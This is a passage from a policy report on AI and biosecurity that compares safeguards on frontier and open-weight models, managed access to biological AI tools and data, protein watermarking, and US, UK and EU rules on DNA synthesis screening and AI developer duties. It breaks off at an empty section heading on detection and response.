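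In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims, but defends a conservative approach where work could serve beneficial or harmful purposes. To reduce this friction, it too gives selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety and security controls.

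The drawbacks and benefits are hard to compare because they differ in kind. Thousands of scientists may each lose a little time, and some medical research may go more slowly. The benefit is a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody can observe that reduction directly. No disclosed case shows that a safeguard prevented an attack. The argument for broad blocking rests on how severe the harm could be, and it is strongest for a newly released model whose abilities the developer doesn't yet understand well. It weakens the longer legitimate scientists wait for an alternative. In August, two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described an access program for scientists as still to come. Developers that block whole fields should publish how long applicants for vetted access wait and how many are rejected, because otherwise nobody can judge whether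 the exemption works.

In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), the bioengineering researcher Kaelber argues that stronger model safeguards probably won't prevent biological threats the way they would prevent cyberattacks, because the pivotal tools for biological design are not language models. Kaelber would put more effort into countering pandemics of known viruses. The point about specialized tools is sound, but less skilled users may need an AI agent to operate those tools, so a safeguard on a language model can still deny them useful help.

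Kaelber's argument is more persuasive against relying on safeguards alone. A RAND report from August, summarized in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, proposes nine measures that also cover materials, detection and deterrence. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. If that is right, governments have some time to build the other measures before much depends on a classifier's accuracy.

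### Open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Once the weights are released, neither the developer nor a government with authority over the developer can control who uses the model or for what. Tests before the release decision should measure what the model can do without safeguards, as SecureBio does for some closed models, because the model's refusals provide little assurance after release.

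Cleaning the training data deserves more attention for these models than for closed ones, since it limits what the model learns. It won't be enough on its own, both for the reasons the Forum gives and because someone with the right data could train the model on what the developer left out.

Monitoring and reporting rules can still apply to companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, since those companies see the requests and can add their own classifiers. When someone runs a model privately, no company is there to do this, so a government has to rely on measures outside AI, such as synthesis screening.

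Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Malicious users can download an open-weight model, so restricting Fable 5.2 denies them only the extra help it could provide. That extra help shrinks as open-weight models improve, but the restrictions still hinder legitimate biologists as much as before. Developers and governments should therefore review each restriction when a strong new open-weight model appears, and lift those that now mainly inconvenience honest users.

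## Access controls on biological AI tools and data

Access controls can help most with biological AI tools and datasets that nobody has released yet. University groups often publish their tools openly along with a paper, and many of these tools are small enough for a laboratory to run on its own machines. The developer then can't monitor or filter their use the way Anthropic and OpenAI can with their own models.

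Filters would be less reliable for these tools even if developers could keep them in place. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that keyword filters and output screening are poorly suited to biology because software cannot yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. They propose checking users instead, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering.

The skill needed to run these tools has limited who could misuse them, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may lower that requirement.

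### How many tools have safeguards

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that 3.2% of the models in its database have any documented safeguard. Leading large language models raise that average, since 95% of them have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the biological models that aren't language models. Developers documented a risk assessment for 2.5% of all models in the database. The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives a similar figure for safeguards, 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

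These percentages overstate the problem, because most biological tools add little to the risk and don't need a safeguard. Some developers may also have taken precautions without documenting them. The safety report's figures for the highest-performing tools are more worrying. It rates 23% of them as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group are fully open, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools is both risky and available to anyone.

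### NTI's managed-access framework

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) set out a system of controlled access. The riskier the tool, the more a user has to prove before using it. The requirements also depend on whether the user downloads the tool or sends requests to a copy hosted by someone else.

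| Risk of the tool | Who may download it | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

A developer that hosts a tool above the lowest level can apply the checks for the level below. The host can watch for unusual patterns of use, ask heavy users for more information and keep built-in protections working. None of this is possible once someone has downloaded the complete tool.

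To count as legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, a user needs stronger proof of identity, perhaps through a video call, and some connection to science, such as publications or conference attendance. For a specific project, the developer looks at documents such as a grant and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. When an order resembles a sequence of concern, DNA suppliers often ask for more, including a biosafety officer's signature, which is reasonable because they ship physical material.

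Developers assign the risk level themselves by considering how someone might misuse the tool. A tool that only predicts whether a protein will interact with another molecule would normally be at level 1. The level rises if the tool draws on new laboratory data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many kinds of organism. Developers can start from an index of misuse-relevant capabilities by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which RAND followed up with *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. But there is no established method for turning such an assessment into a level, and many academic groups have no biosecurity specialist to ask. Developers also have an incentive to choose a low level, which means less work and more users. Someone other than the developer, such as the funder, should confirm the rating of any tool that might belong at level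 3 or 4.

The framework is too permissive in letting users with a suitable project download even level 4 tools so that other scientists can examine and build on the work. Carter and Butchello would forbid further sharing by license and suggest a signed agreement, but neither measure would recover a leaked copy. They also mention hosting the model's weights in a protected system that prevents downloads. This should be the default for level 4 tools, with reviewers working inside the system.

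Biology already uses tiered access. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, through a hosted service, while academic and other noncommercial users can apply for the weights. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires registration with an institutional email address. These cases show that scientists will accept some checks, but not that the checks stop misuse. Companies often adopt them partly to protect commercial interests. The framework is based on interviews, six case studies and an expert workshop, so the evidence for its security benefits is expert judgment.

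### Biosecurity Data Levels

Controlling the data could prevent some risky tools from being built. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank pathogen data by how much it could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues took the idea to a wider audience in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy article in *Science*.

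| Level | General meaning | Condition for access | Examples of security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General background on some viruses | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual activity, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data relevant to serious animal outbreaks | Accredited identity | The BDL-1 measures, plus hardware security keys and watermarks |
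| BDL-3 | Data relevant to serious human disease | Approval of the intended use | The BDL-2 measures, plus work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that could make a pandemic worse | Screening in advance | The BDL-3 measures, plus stronger identity checks and fuller records |

The BDL names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unconnected, so data at BDL-3 need not come from a laboratory at biosafety level 3.

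At the top two levels, the main protection is the secure research environment. Researchers send their code to the environment instead of downloading the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than most analyses of health records, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared facility, with user fees to help run it. They would also prevent researchers from taking away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, since the model could retain much of the information in that data.

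The proposal applies only to new data, because people may already have copied public data. New data is also expensive to produce and requires expertise, while code and computing power are widely available. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect biological tools to keep depending on large datasets, because the tools learn patterns where scientists don't know the underlying rules. Good datasets are still scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies report. NTI points out that much biological data has yet to be generated. A rule that starts now could therefore cover much of the data that future tools will learn from.

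Under the proposal, scientists would classify their data before collecting it, using rules from an independent Pathogen Data Board. A committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues insist on deadlines because the US National Institutes of Health committees that control access to genetic data can take months to decide, and researchers have few ways to challenge them. They also want the rules to cover privately funded laboratories, which many earlier US research rules left to voluntary commitments.

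### Whether leaving data out lowers a model's abilities

Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models whose developers left some virus data out of training. Both did worse on tests related to the missing data. This is direct evidence that the choice of training data affects performance, although a poor score on a scientific benchmark only indirectly measures how useful a model would be to someone planning harm.

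However, Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI and tests models, found that one filtered model still performed about as well on misuse-related tasks as unfiltered models, though too unreliably to be easily weaponized. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* suggests that filtering might fall short because living things share ancestry, so what a model learns from one group of organisms may also apply to another. Nobody knows how much of this knowledge transfers, but if much of it does, restricting data on a few viruses would achieve little.

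Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They base their upper levels on the assumption that detailed laboratory measurements are especially important for dangerous abilities, but some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone. They call for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect. Until there are more such experiments, the case for controls is strongest at the highest level, which covers little data and the most serious harm. It is weaker at BDL-1, where restrictions would affect many more scientists and the evidence that they would help is mixed.

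### SynthID Bio

A watermark can record that a design came from a tool with restrictions, though it doesn't restrict who can use the tool. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for synthetic biology in September. An algorithm adjusts some of a protein's building blocks, called amino acids, to form a pattern that software can detect but people won't notice. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, a DNA supplier could use a key to confirm that the watermark is present and matches what the customer has said about the order.

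A watermark would help reviewers assess orders for AI-designed proteins that resemble nothing in the screening databases. If it shows that the design came from a tool with good safeguards, the reviewer has some reassurance and can finish sooner.

Researchers could not use a watermark that stopped their proteins from working, so DeepMind made watermarked and ordinary versions of proteins designed to attach to three different targets. *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the two versions succeeded equally often and attached equally strongly. This is good evidence for proteins of this kind, but other kinds may tolerate changes less well. In early work with Stanford University and the Arc Institute, DeepMind also watermarked the genome of a virus that infects bacteria, and the virus still functioned.

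The absence of a watermark proves nothing, because natural proteins don't have one and neither do designs from tools whose developers haven't adopted watermarking. If, for illustration, one order in ten carried a watermark, a supplier that treated unmarked orders as suspicious would have to investigate 90% of its orders, almost all of them legitimate.

DeepMind says that making the watermark resistant to deliberate tampering remains a challenge. Experts quoted in Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* also warn that AI could remove it. Removing the watermark would not help a malicious customer get past DNA screening, because a design without one goes through the usual checks. A false watermark would be more serious, because it could lead suppliers to check a dangerous order less closely. Suppliers should therefore keep screening the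 sequence and the customer even when a watermark is present.

For the same reason, suppliers need to know how often the software detects a watermark that isn't there. DeepMind calls detection near-perfect in its announcement but gives no rate. James Diggans, who leads biosecurity policy at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience and commented on the research before publication, calls watermarking "a promising new addition to the biosecurity toolbox". NTI suggests combining watermarking with a standard it is developing for information about a design, which would help suppliers understand what an unfamiliar protein is for.

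### The open-science objection

Scientists publish their tools and data so that others can check the results, repeat the work and build on it. Most journals and many funders require this. Some developers whom Carter and Butchello interviewed had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back. A young researcher who restricts a tool may therefore have fewer places to publish.

Researchers' careers depend on openness in other ways too. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic who serves on promotion committees, notes that it took years to persuade such committees to give credit for open-source software, and that most still wouldn't count a controlled release as a comparable achievement. A researcher who chose controlled release would also have to maintain a hosted service long after the grant had ended.

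Supporters of controls reply that nearly all biological data and most tools would remain open. Carter and Butchello also count peer review, reproducing results and developing a tool further as legitimate reasons for access. Bloomfield and colleagues add that controlling the most sensitive data could make open model releases safer, because it would be harder to add dangerous abilities afterwards.

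These replies answer the scientific objection better than the practical one. A reviewer can examine a restricted tool if someone grants access, but a university group still needs staff to answer applications and money to run the service. Carter and Butchello ask funders to provide free or cheap hosting because they found that the small organizations in their case studies struggled with hosting and legal costs, while US national laboratories were confident they could manage. Without that support, a rule requiring controlled access would push tool development toward large institutions, or many groups would ignore it.

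The objection is strongest against checks on low-risk tools. Many of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that simple registration would reduce risk without much burden. It would discourage casual misuse and leave a record, but a state laboratory could easily pass the check with an institutional email address. A small group with high staff turnover may find even this check hard to maintain, so its effort would be better spent on the few tools at the upper levels.

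### Sharing data during an outbreak

Restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the data levels would have worked in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on January 10, and vaccine developers were using it and related data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early research might have fallen into the restricted levels.

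Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this and would remove restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". But in January 2020, it wasn't clear how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would become, and a panel of experts might have delayed giving vaccine developers the data until it had better evidence.

The exception should therefore take effect automatically, for example when a health agency reports an unexplained cluster of serious illness, and the panel should decide only whether to end it. False alarms would make some sensitive data permanently public. This is acceptable for most data, because the main benefit of sharing comes in the first weeks. For the small amount of data at BDL-4, fast access for vaccine developers and public-health laboratories may be enough without public release.

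### Access for poorer institutions

Legitimacy checks, like those on DNA orders, tend to favor people at well-known institutions. A scientist at a new institute in a poor country may have few publications and no institutional email address. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person to make the decision rather than an automatic check. But reviewers with more discretion can treat similar applicants differently. The deadlines and appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for data would be just as useful for tools.

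Hosting can also widen access. To use a free download, a laboratory may need powerful computers and someone who can install the software, but it needs neither to use a hosted tool with a simple interface. Carter and Butchello conclude that controlled access can reach more people than open release. This is plausible if the service is free or cheap and remains available. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to an equitable platform for its own tools.

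But users of a hosted tool depend on the host. Some international researchers might be unable to use a platform run by the US government, or might not trust it. One interviewee said that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves if they fear that their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. An international host would help researchers who can't use or don't trust a US platform. Addressing the fear of being identified requires strict limits on who can see users' identities and requests.

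### Copies already released

The most obvious objection is that many powerful tools are already public, and Carter and Butchello agree that some version of them will probably always be available. So, as with general-purpose models, a new restriction denies malicious users only what the restricted tool can do that the open ones can't.

That advantage shrinks as open tools improve, unless the improvement depends on new data that is restricted. Bloomfield and colleagues say their system of data controls will also work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because open data from one country is available in all the others.

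*Protein design, generative AI and biological security* points out that a designed protein poses a risk only when someone makes it, so synthesis screening still offers some protection against tools that can no longer be withdrawn. For new tools, the easiest time to act is before training begins. A funder can ask for a risk rating and a release plan with the grant application, and pay for hosting if the tool will need it.

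## What the law requires and how compliance is checked

The strictest US rule on synthesis screening applies to researchers who take federal money, and it won't be fully in force until October 2027. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance, while the European Union has proposed a law that would cover every seller of synthetic DNA. AI rules apply to the largest models and depend mostly on developers' own disclosures.

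Governments can check and enforce a rule at four levels. The lowest is self-declaration, in which a company states that it complies. In an audit, an outsider examines the company's records and procedures. Independent testing shows more, because the tester tries out the system, for example by placing harmless trial orders. Penalties make it expensive to get caught breaking a rule, but they don't reveal who is breaking it. A heavy fine without testing may therefore change less than a modest fine that a careless company is likely to have to pay.

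### US policy before November 2026

Screening began with software that private groups developed in the mid-2000s for DNA suppliers to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). HHS issued the first government guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary, and the industry turned it into its own standards. HHS replaced its guidance with a broader version in 2023.

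In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. Researchers could spend this money only with suppliers that met the standards in OSTP's framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned timetable. From April 26, 2025, suppliers were to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against government lists of controlled agents and toxins, and verify the customer when a sequence was flagged. From October 13, 2026, they were to screen sequences of 50 nucleotides or more, cover more kinds of harmful sequence, and look for dangerous combinations of short orders.

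Companies declared their own compliance. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024), a compliance guide for makers of benchtop synthesizers, a company could post a statement on its website or send one to the federally funded customer and the agency paying for the work.

The framework lost its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the order on AI that had led to it. On May 5, nine days after the first stage was due to take effect, he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The new order also sought to extend screening to research without federal funding.

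OSTP missed the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* said that nobody could be sure which standards applied. ASPR, the HHS agency for emergency preparedness, posted a notice on its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* promising an update once a new framework was available. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to OSTP asking whether one existed.

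The same executive order led to a separate policy on dangerous experiments in July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. That policy replaced the 2024 oversight rules for dual-use research and for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

### The national policy of November 5, 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening fifteen months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy requires recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The 2024 framework had applied to purchases made with federal money. The new duty reaches much further if it covers everything a recipient buys, including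 purchases funded by a company or charity. Universities need to know whether it does before the deadline.

To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, up from three in the 2023 HHS guidance. The CITI Program, a company that trains research staff, notes in its guide *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that suppliers, equipment makers and outside vendors may meet the requirements individually or jointly. A small supplier could therefore hire a screening company instead of building its own system.

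NIST has the largest role. It will write the standards for screening and verification, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test both screeners and suppliers. The new tests will show much more than NIST's existing monthly software test if they include unannounced trial orders.

The rule for benchtop synthesizers is stricter than in 2024, when the framework dealt with their sale. A new machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized. Checking at the time of use matters because a machine can stay in service for years after an honest first buyer has sold it. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has verified.

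Verified screeners will also send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. NIST will standardize the procedures and timelines. Direct reporting makes it harder for a supplier to refuse an order without telling anyone, but it could overwhelm the authorities. In the earlier example of 100,000 orders, the FBI would receive about 1,000 reports for the one order worth stopping. The number of reports will depend largely on whether NIST asks for every flag or only for those that remain after a first review.

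A buyer that violates the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to control purchasing centrally. Compliance also affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. That law lets private individuals, including employees who know that an institution has lied about compliance, sue on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered. Suppliers risk losing their certification, and with it their federally funded customers.

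The requirements take effect in phases over 340 days, with the last taking effect in October 2027. The 50-nucleotide rule will thus start about a year later than the 2024 framework planned. The new policy does not replace the relevant parts of the 2023 HHS guidance until it is fully implemented.

HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of certified suppliers, so outsiders will be able to check whether a supplier is certified. The list will be much better evidence than a supplier's own statement. But IFP's objection to public lists applies here, because an unlisted supplier can still legally sell to private customers.

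### What critics say is missing

Biosecurity specialists broadly welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王, who cites *Science*'s coverage. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio call the policy a big step toward their 2030 targets but say some challenges remain.

The main complaint is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. By one estimate, 25% of the work on human pathogens in the United States is done without federal funding. The share of DNA orders outside the policy could be quite different, because many orders come from pharmaceutical companies and contract research firms whose work does not involve pathogens. The policy encourages applying it to all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism to enforce this.

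Suppliers with both kinds of customer may well screen everyone, since running two systems is awkward. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut competitors that do.

Funding is another difficulty. NIST has to do a great deal in under a year, but the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money is assured. HHS, which has to maintain the supplier list, may also be a weak point. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that cuts to HHS's staff and budget have already stalled important biosecurity work. If NIST verifies screeners late or HHS is slow to list suppliers, agencies will have to postpone the deadline or leave researchers with few suppliers to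 buy from. Universities will also need staff, and Esvelt expects a large increase in work for their biosafety officers.

The third gap, which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out, is that the policy doesn't require manufacturers to replace or buy back machines already in laboratories. Nobody has published how many machines in use could not meet the new standard, so the government can't yet say how much a mandatory buyback would cost. A register of existing machines would be a cheap first step.

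Esvelt also objects to the length rule because it leaves out orders shorter than 50 nucleotides. Monrad and colleagues agree that screening has to cover shorter sequences and are working on technical and policy solutions. Lowering the limit by itself would produce more false alarms, so a shared clearinghouse for flagged orders would help here too.

Gronvall also objects more broadly that a rule about synthesis leaves other routes open, because scientists can modify DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. Gronvall supports screening as one measure among many and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness. Sentinel Bio is responding to the same concern with a program on contract research organizations, automated laboratories and suppliers of biological materials. Screening is still worthwhile, but these other routes limit how much security a government should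 expect from a perfect score on NIST's tests.

The policy is also easy to undo. A future president could revise or withdraw it at any time, as quickly happened with the 2024 framework. The policy itself calls for a review at least every four years.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could give screening a firmer legal basis and extend it to private buyers. In 2023, Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey proposed mandatory standards in the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. The following year, five Republicans and five Democrats signed a letter urging the White House to require screening, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector,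 and it has its own enforcement mechanism. The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants Congress to merge them. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer selling to customers in the United States or abroad, whoever funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would get explicit authority to verify screeners and test them against AI-designed sequences. The most important change from the November policy would be that the duty falls on the seller, so a malicious buyer would gain nothing by avoiding federal money.

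Support for legislation is unusually wide. An open letter of June 4, 2026, organized by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and IFP, called for mandatory screening and record keeping. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

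The letter is good evidence that the leading suppliers can accept a mandate, but weaker evidence that a mandate would be cheap for everyone. Suppliers that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to pay for screening too, and AI companies would get a stronger safeguard that others pay for. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones and may shape the rules in their own favor. They suggest encouraging a competitive market in outside screening services, which would spare small suppliers the cost of building their own.

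The signatories asked Congress to act during the current session, which is nearly over. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. NTI is now aiming for enactment early in the next Congress. The letter, reproduced in GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, also invites states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines. Legislators in New York and California have introduced such bills. State laws could take effect before a federal one, but unless they use NIST's definitions, suppliers would have to screen one order in several ways.

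A US law would also affect foreign suppliers, who would have to comply to sell there. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US accounts for around 30% to 40% of worldwide synthetic DNA purchases, and that a requirement covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. The November policy has a similar but weaker effect, because a foreign supplier can ignore it and still sell to private American customers.

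### Britain and the European Union

Britain's guidance closely resembles the 2023 American guidance, but Mehta and Hopkins point out that nothing comparable to the US funding condition backs it. Suppliers can say they follow DSIT's recommendations, but the guidance provides for no official audit or test to check such claims, and no fines. Mehta and Hopkins list no British bill to make screening mandatory, though parts of their comparison date from March 2026.

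The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 16, 2025 would require screening by all businesses that sell or manufacture nucleic acids in the European Union. Member states would audit suppliers, concentrating on those that pose the greatest risk, and could impose penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Until the proposal is adopted, it is not binding, and the European Parliament and the member states can still change it.

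RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* argues that uneven screening discourages even suppliers that recognize its value. A mandate would remedy this if national authorities enforced it equally well. But if enforcement is left to member states, a supplier based in a country with few inspectors could sell throughout the single market, and its customers in other countries could not tell how thorough its last audit was.

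An audit also shows less than a trial order, because an inspector sees the written procedure but may not learn whether staff follow it. The European proposal covers more suppliers, but the American policy has stronger checks. A new law could combine the two by placing the duty on all sellers and having a technical agency test them.

### Duties on AI developers

AI safety laws leave developers to do most of the checking themselves. The main ones treat help with biological weapons as one of several catastrophic risks.

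The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

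Developers that follow the code must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They write a safety framework setting out the level of risk they will accept, and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model covered. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can show the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

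Outsiders see much less than the AI Office does. Under the code, developers need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to deal with systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive details. A foreign government may therefore learn that a report exists but not what the biology tests found.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of the risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though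 the law doesn't require them to use any.

SB 53 makes a company's published promises enforceable. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the company writes the framework, so a cautious lawyer may advise it to promise less. Whistleblower protections partly make up for the lack of audits, because employees can see whether the company ran the tests it described.

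New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the California model. As agreed at signing, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so there is no enforcement record yet.

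Incident reporting under these laws would probably miss much of what governments want to know about biological misuse. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by harm that has occurred or by a failure to control the model, and the EU's definition of a serious incident is also based mainly on actual harm. A suspicious research project that a developer detects and blocks doesn't clearly fit either definition. Anthropic made its September disclosures voluntarily, and another developer with similar cases might not have to tell anyone. Requiring developers to report serious suspected attempts at misuse confidentially would be more useful here than shortening the deadline for reporting disasters.

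The laws also leave out most biological AI tools. These tools usually need far less computing power than the thresholds, and many are too specialized to count as general-purpose models. Changing the thresholds would be a poor remedy, because computing power is a weak guide to whether a small tool is dangerous. Funding conditions and rules on data suit these tools better.

None of the three laws settles who would pay if a model contributed to a biological attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) separately discusses liability for the biological risks of AI models. Liability could encourage caution without requiring a regulator to choose the right test, although a court would struggle to establish how much a model's answers had contributed to an attack.

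The table compares the instruments by the kind of check they provide.

| Instrument | Self-declaration | Audit | Independent testing | Maximum penalty | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US screening policy, 2026 | No longer enough | Eight years of records available for review | NIST tests screeners and suppliers | Five years without federal funding, for buyers | Whether a supplier is on the public list |
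| UK screening guidance | Supplier's own statement | None required | None required | None | The statement |
| EU Biotech Act (proposed) | Not enough | By member states, according to risk | Possible within an audit | 5% of global revenue | Nothing yet |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Framework and model reports | AI Office can demand documents | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; AI Office can also test | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any published summaries |
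| California SB 53 | Published framework and model reports | None required | Optional, but developers must disclose its extent | $1 million per violation | Whether the documents exist and fit the company's visible conduct |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety protocols | Oversight by a state office | None required | $3 million for a repeat violation | The protocols and the office's annual reports |

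### What is known about actual compliance

The broadest figure on DNA suppliers comes from a map kept by IBBIS, the nonprofit that also holds the restricted data from Microsoft's study. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others screen without advertising it, and many work in countries whose governments have never raised the subject, so the figure can't be turned into a rate of noncompliance. It does show how little an outsider can learn from public statements.

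Mehta and Hopkins call China the largest market without national guidance on screening, yet major Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke take part in the industry consortium and declare that they screen. A foreign customer can confirm that they take part but cannot check how they handled particular orders.

There can be no compliance data for the November policy until its requirements apply. NIST's monthly results will then provide a partial baseline, but they come from suppliers that volunteered and are probably better than average. There appear to be no official figures on how many suppliers follow the British guidance or how many customers they have turned away because of it.

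Evidence of compliance by AI developers is no better. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and a careful reader can compare it with the company's later safety documents, as the reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 did. But usually only the company's staff and regulators with access to its records can tell whether it ran every test it promised, or used the safeguards it described on every version of the model.

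Regulators could fill some of these gaps without exposing weak suppliers or revealing hazardous information. NIST could publish how many trial orders it placed each year, what share of suppliers handled them correctly and how many corrected their mistakes by the next test. The AI Office could publish how many model reports included an independent biology test and how often it asked the developer for changes.

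## Exercises and outbreaks as evidence on detection and response

Once a dangerous agent is spreading, the damage depends largely on how soon someone notices and how fast health services act. Real outbreaks give the best evidence on both. Exercises are better at showing where officials would get stuck, but they can't show how likely an attack is.

### From the first patients to a vaccine

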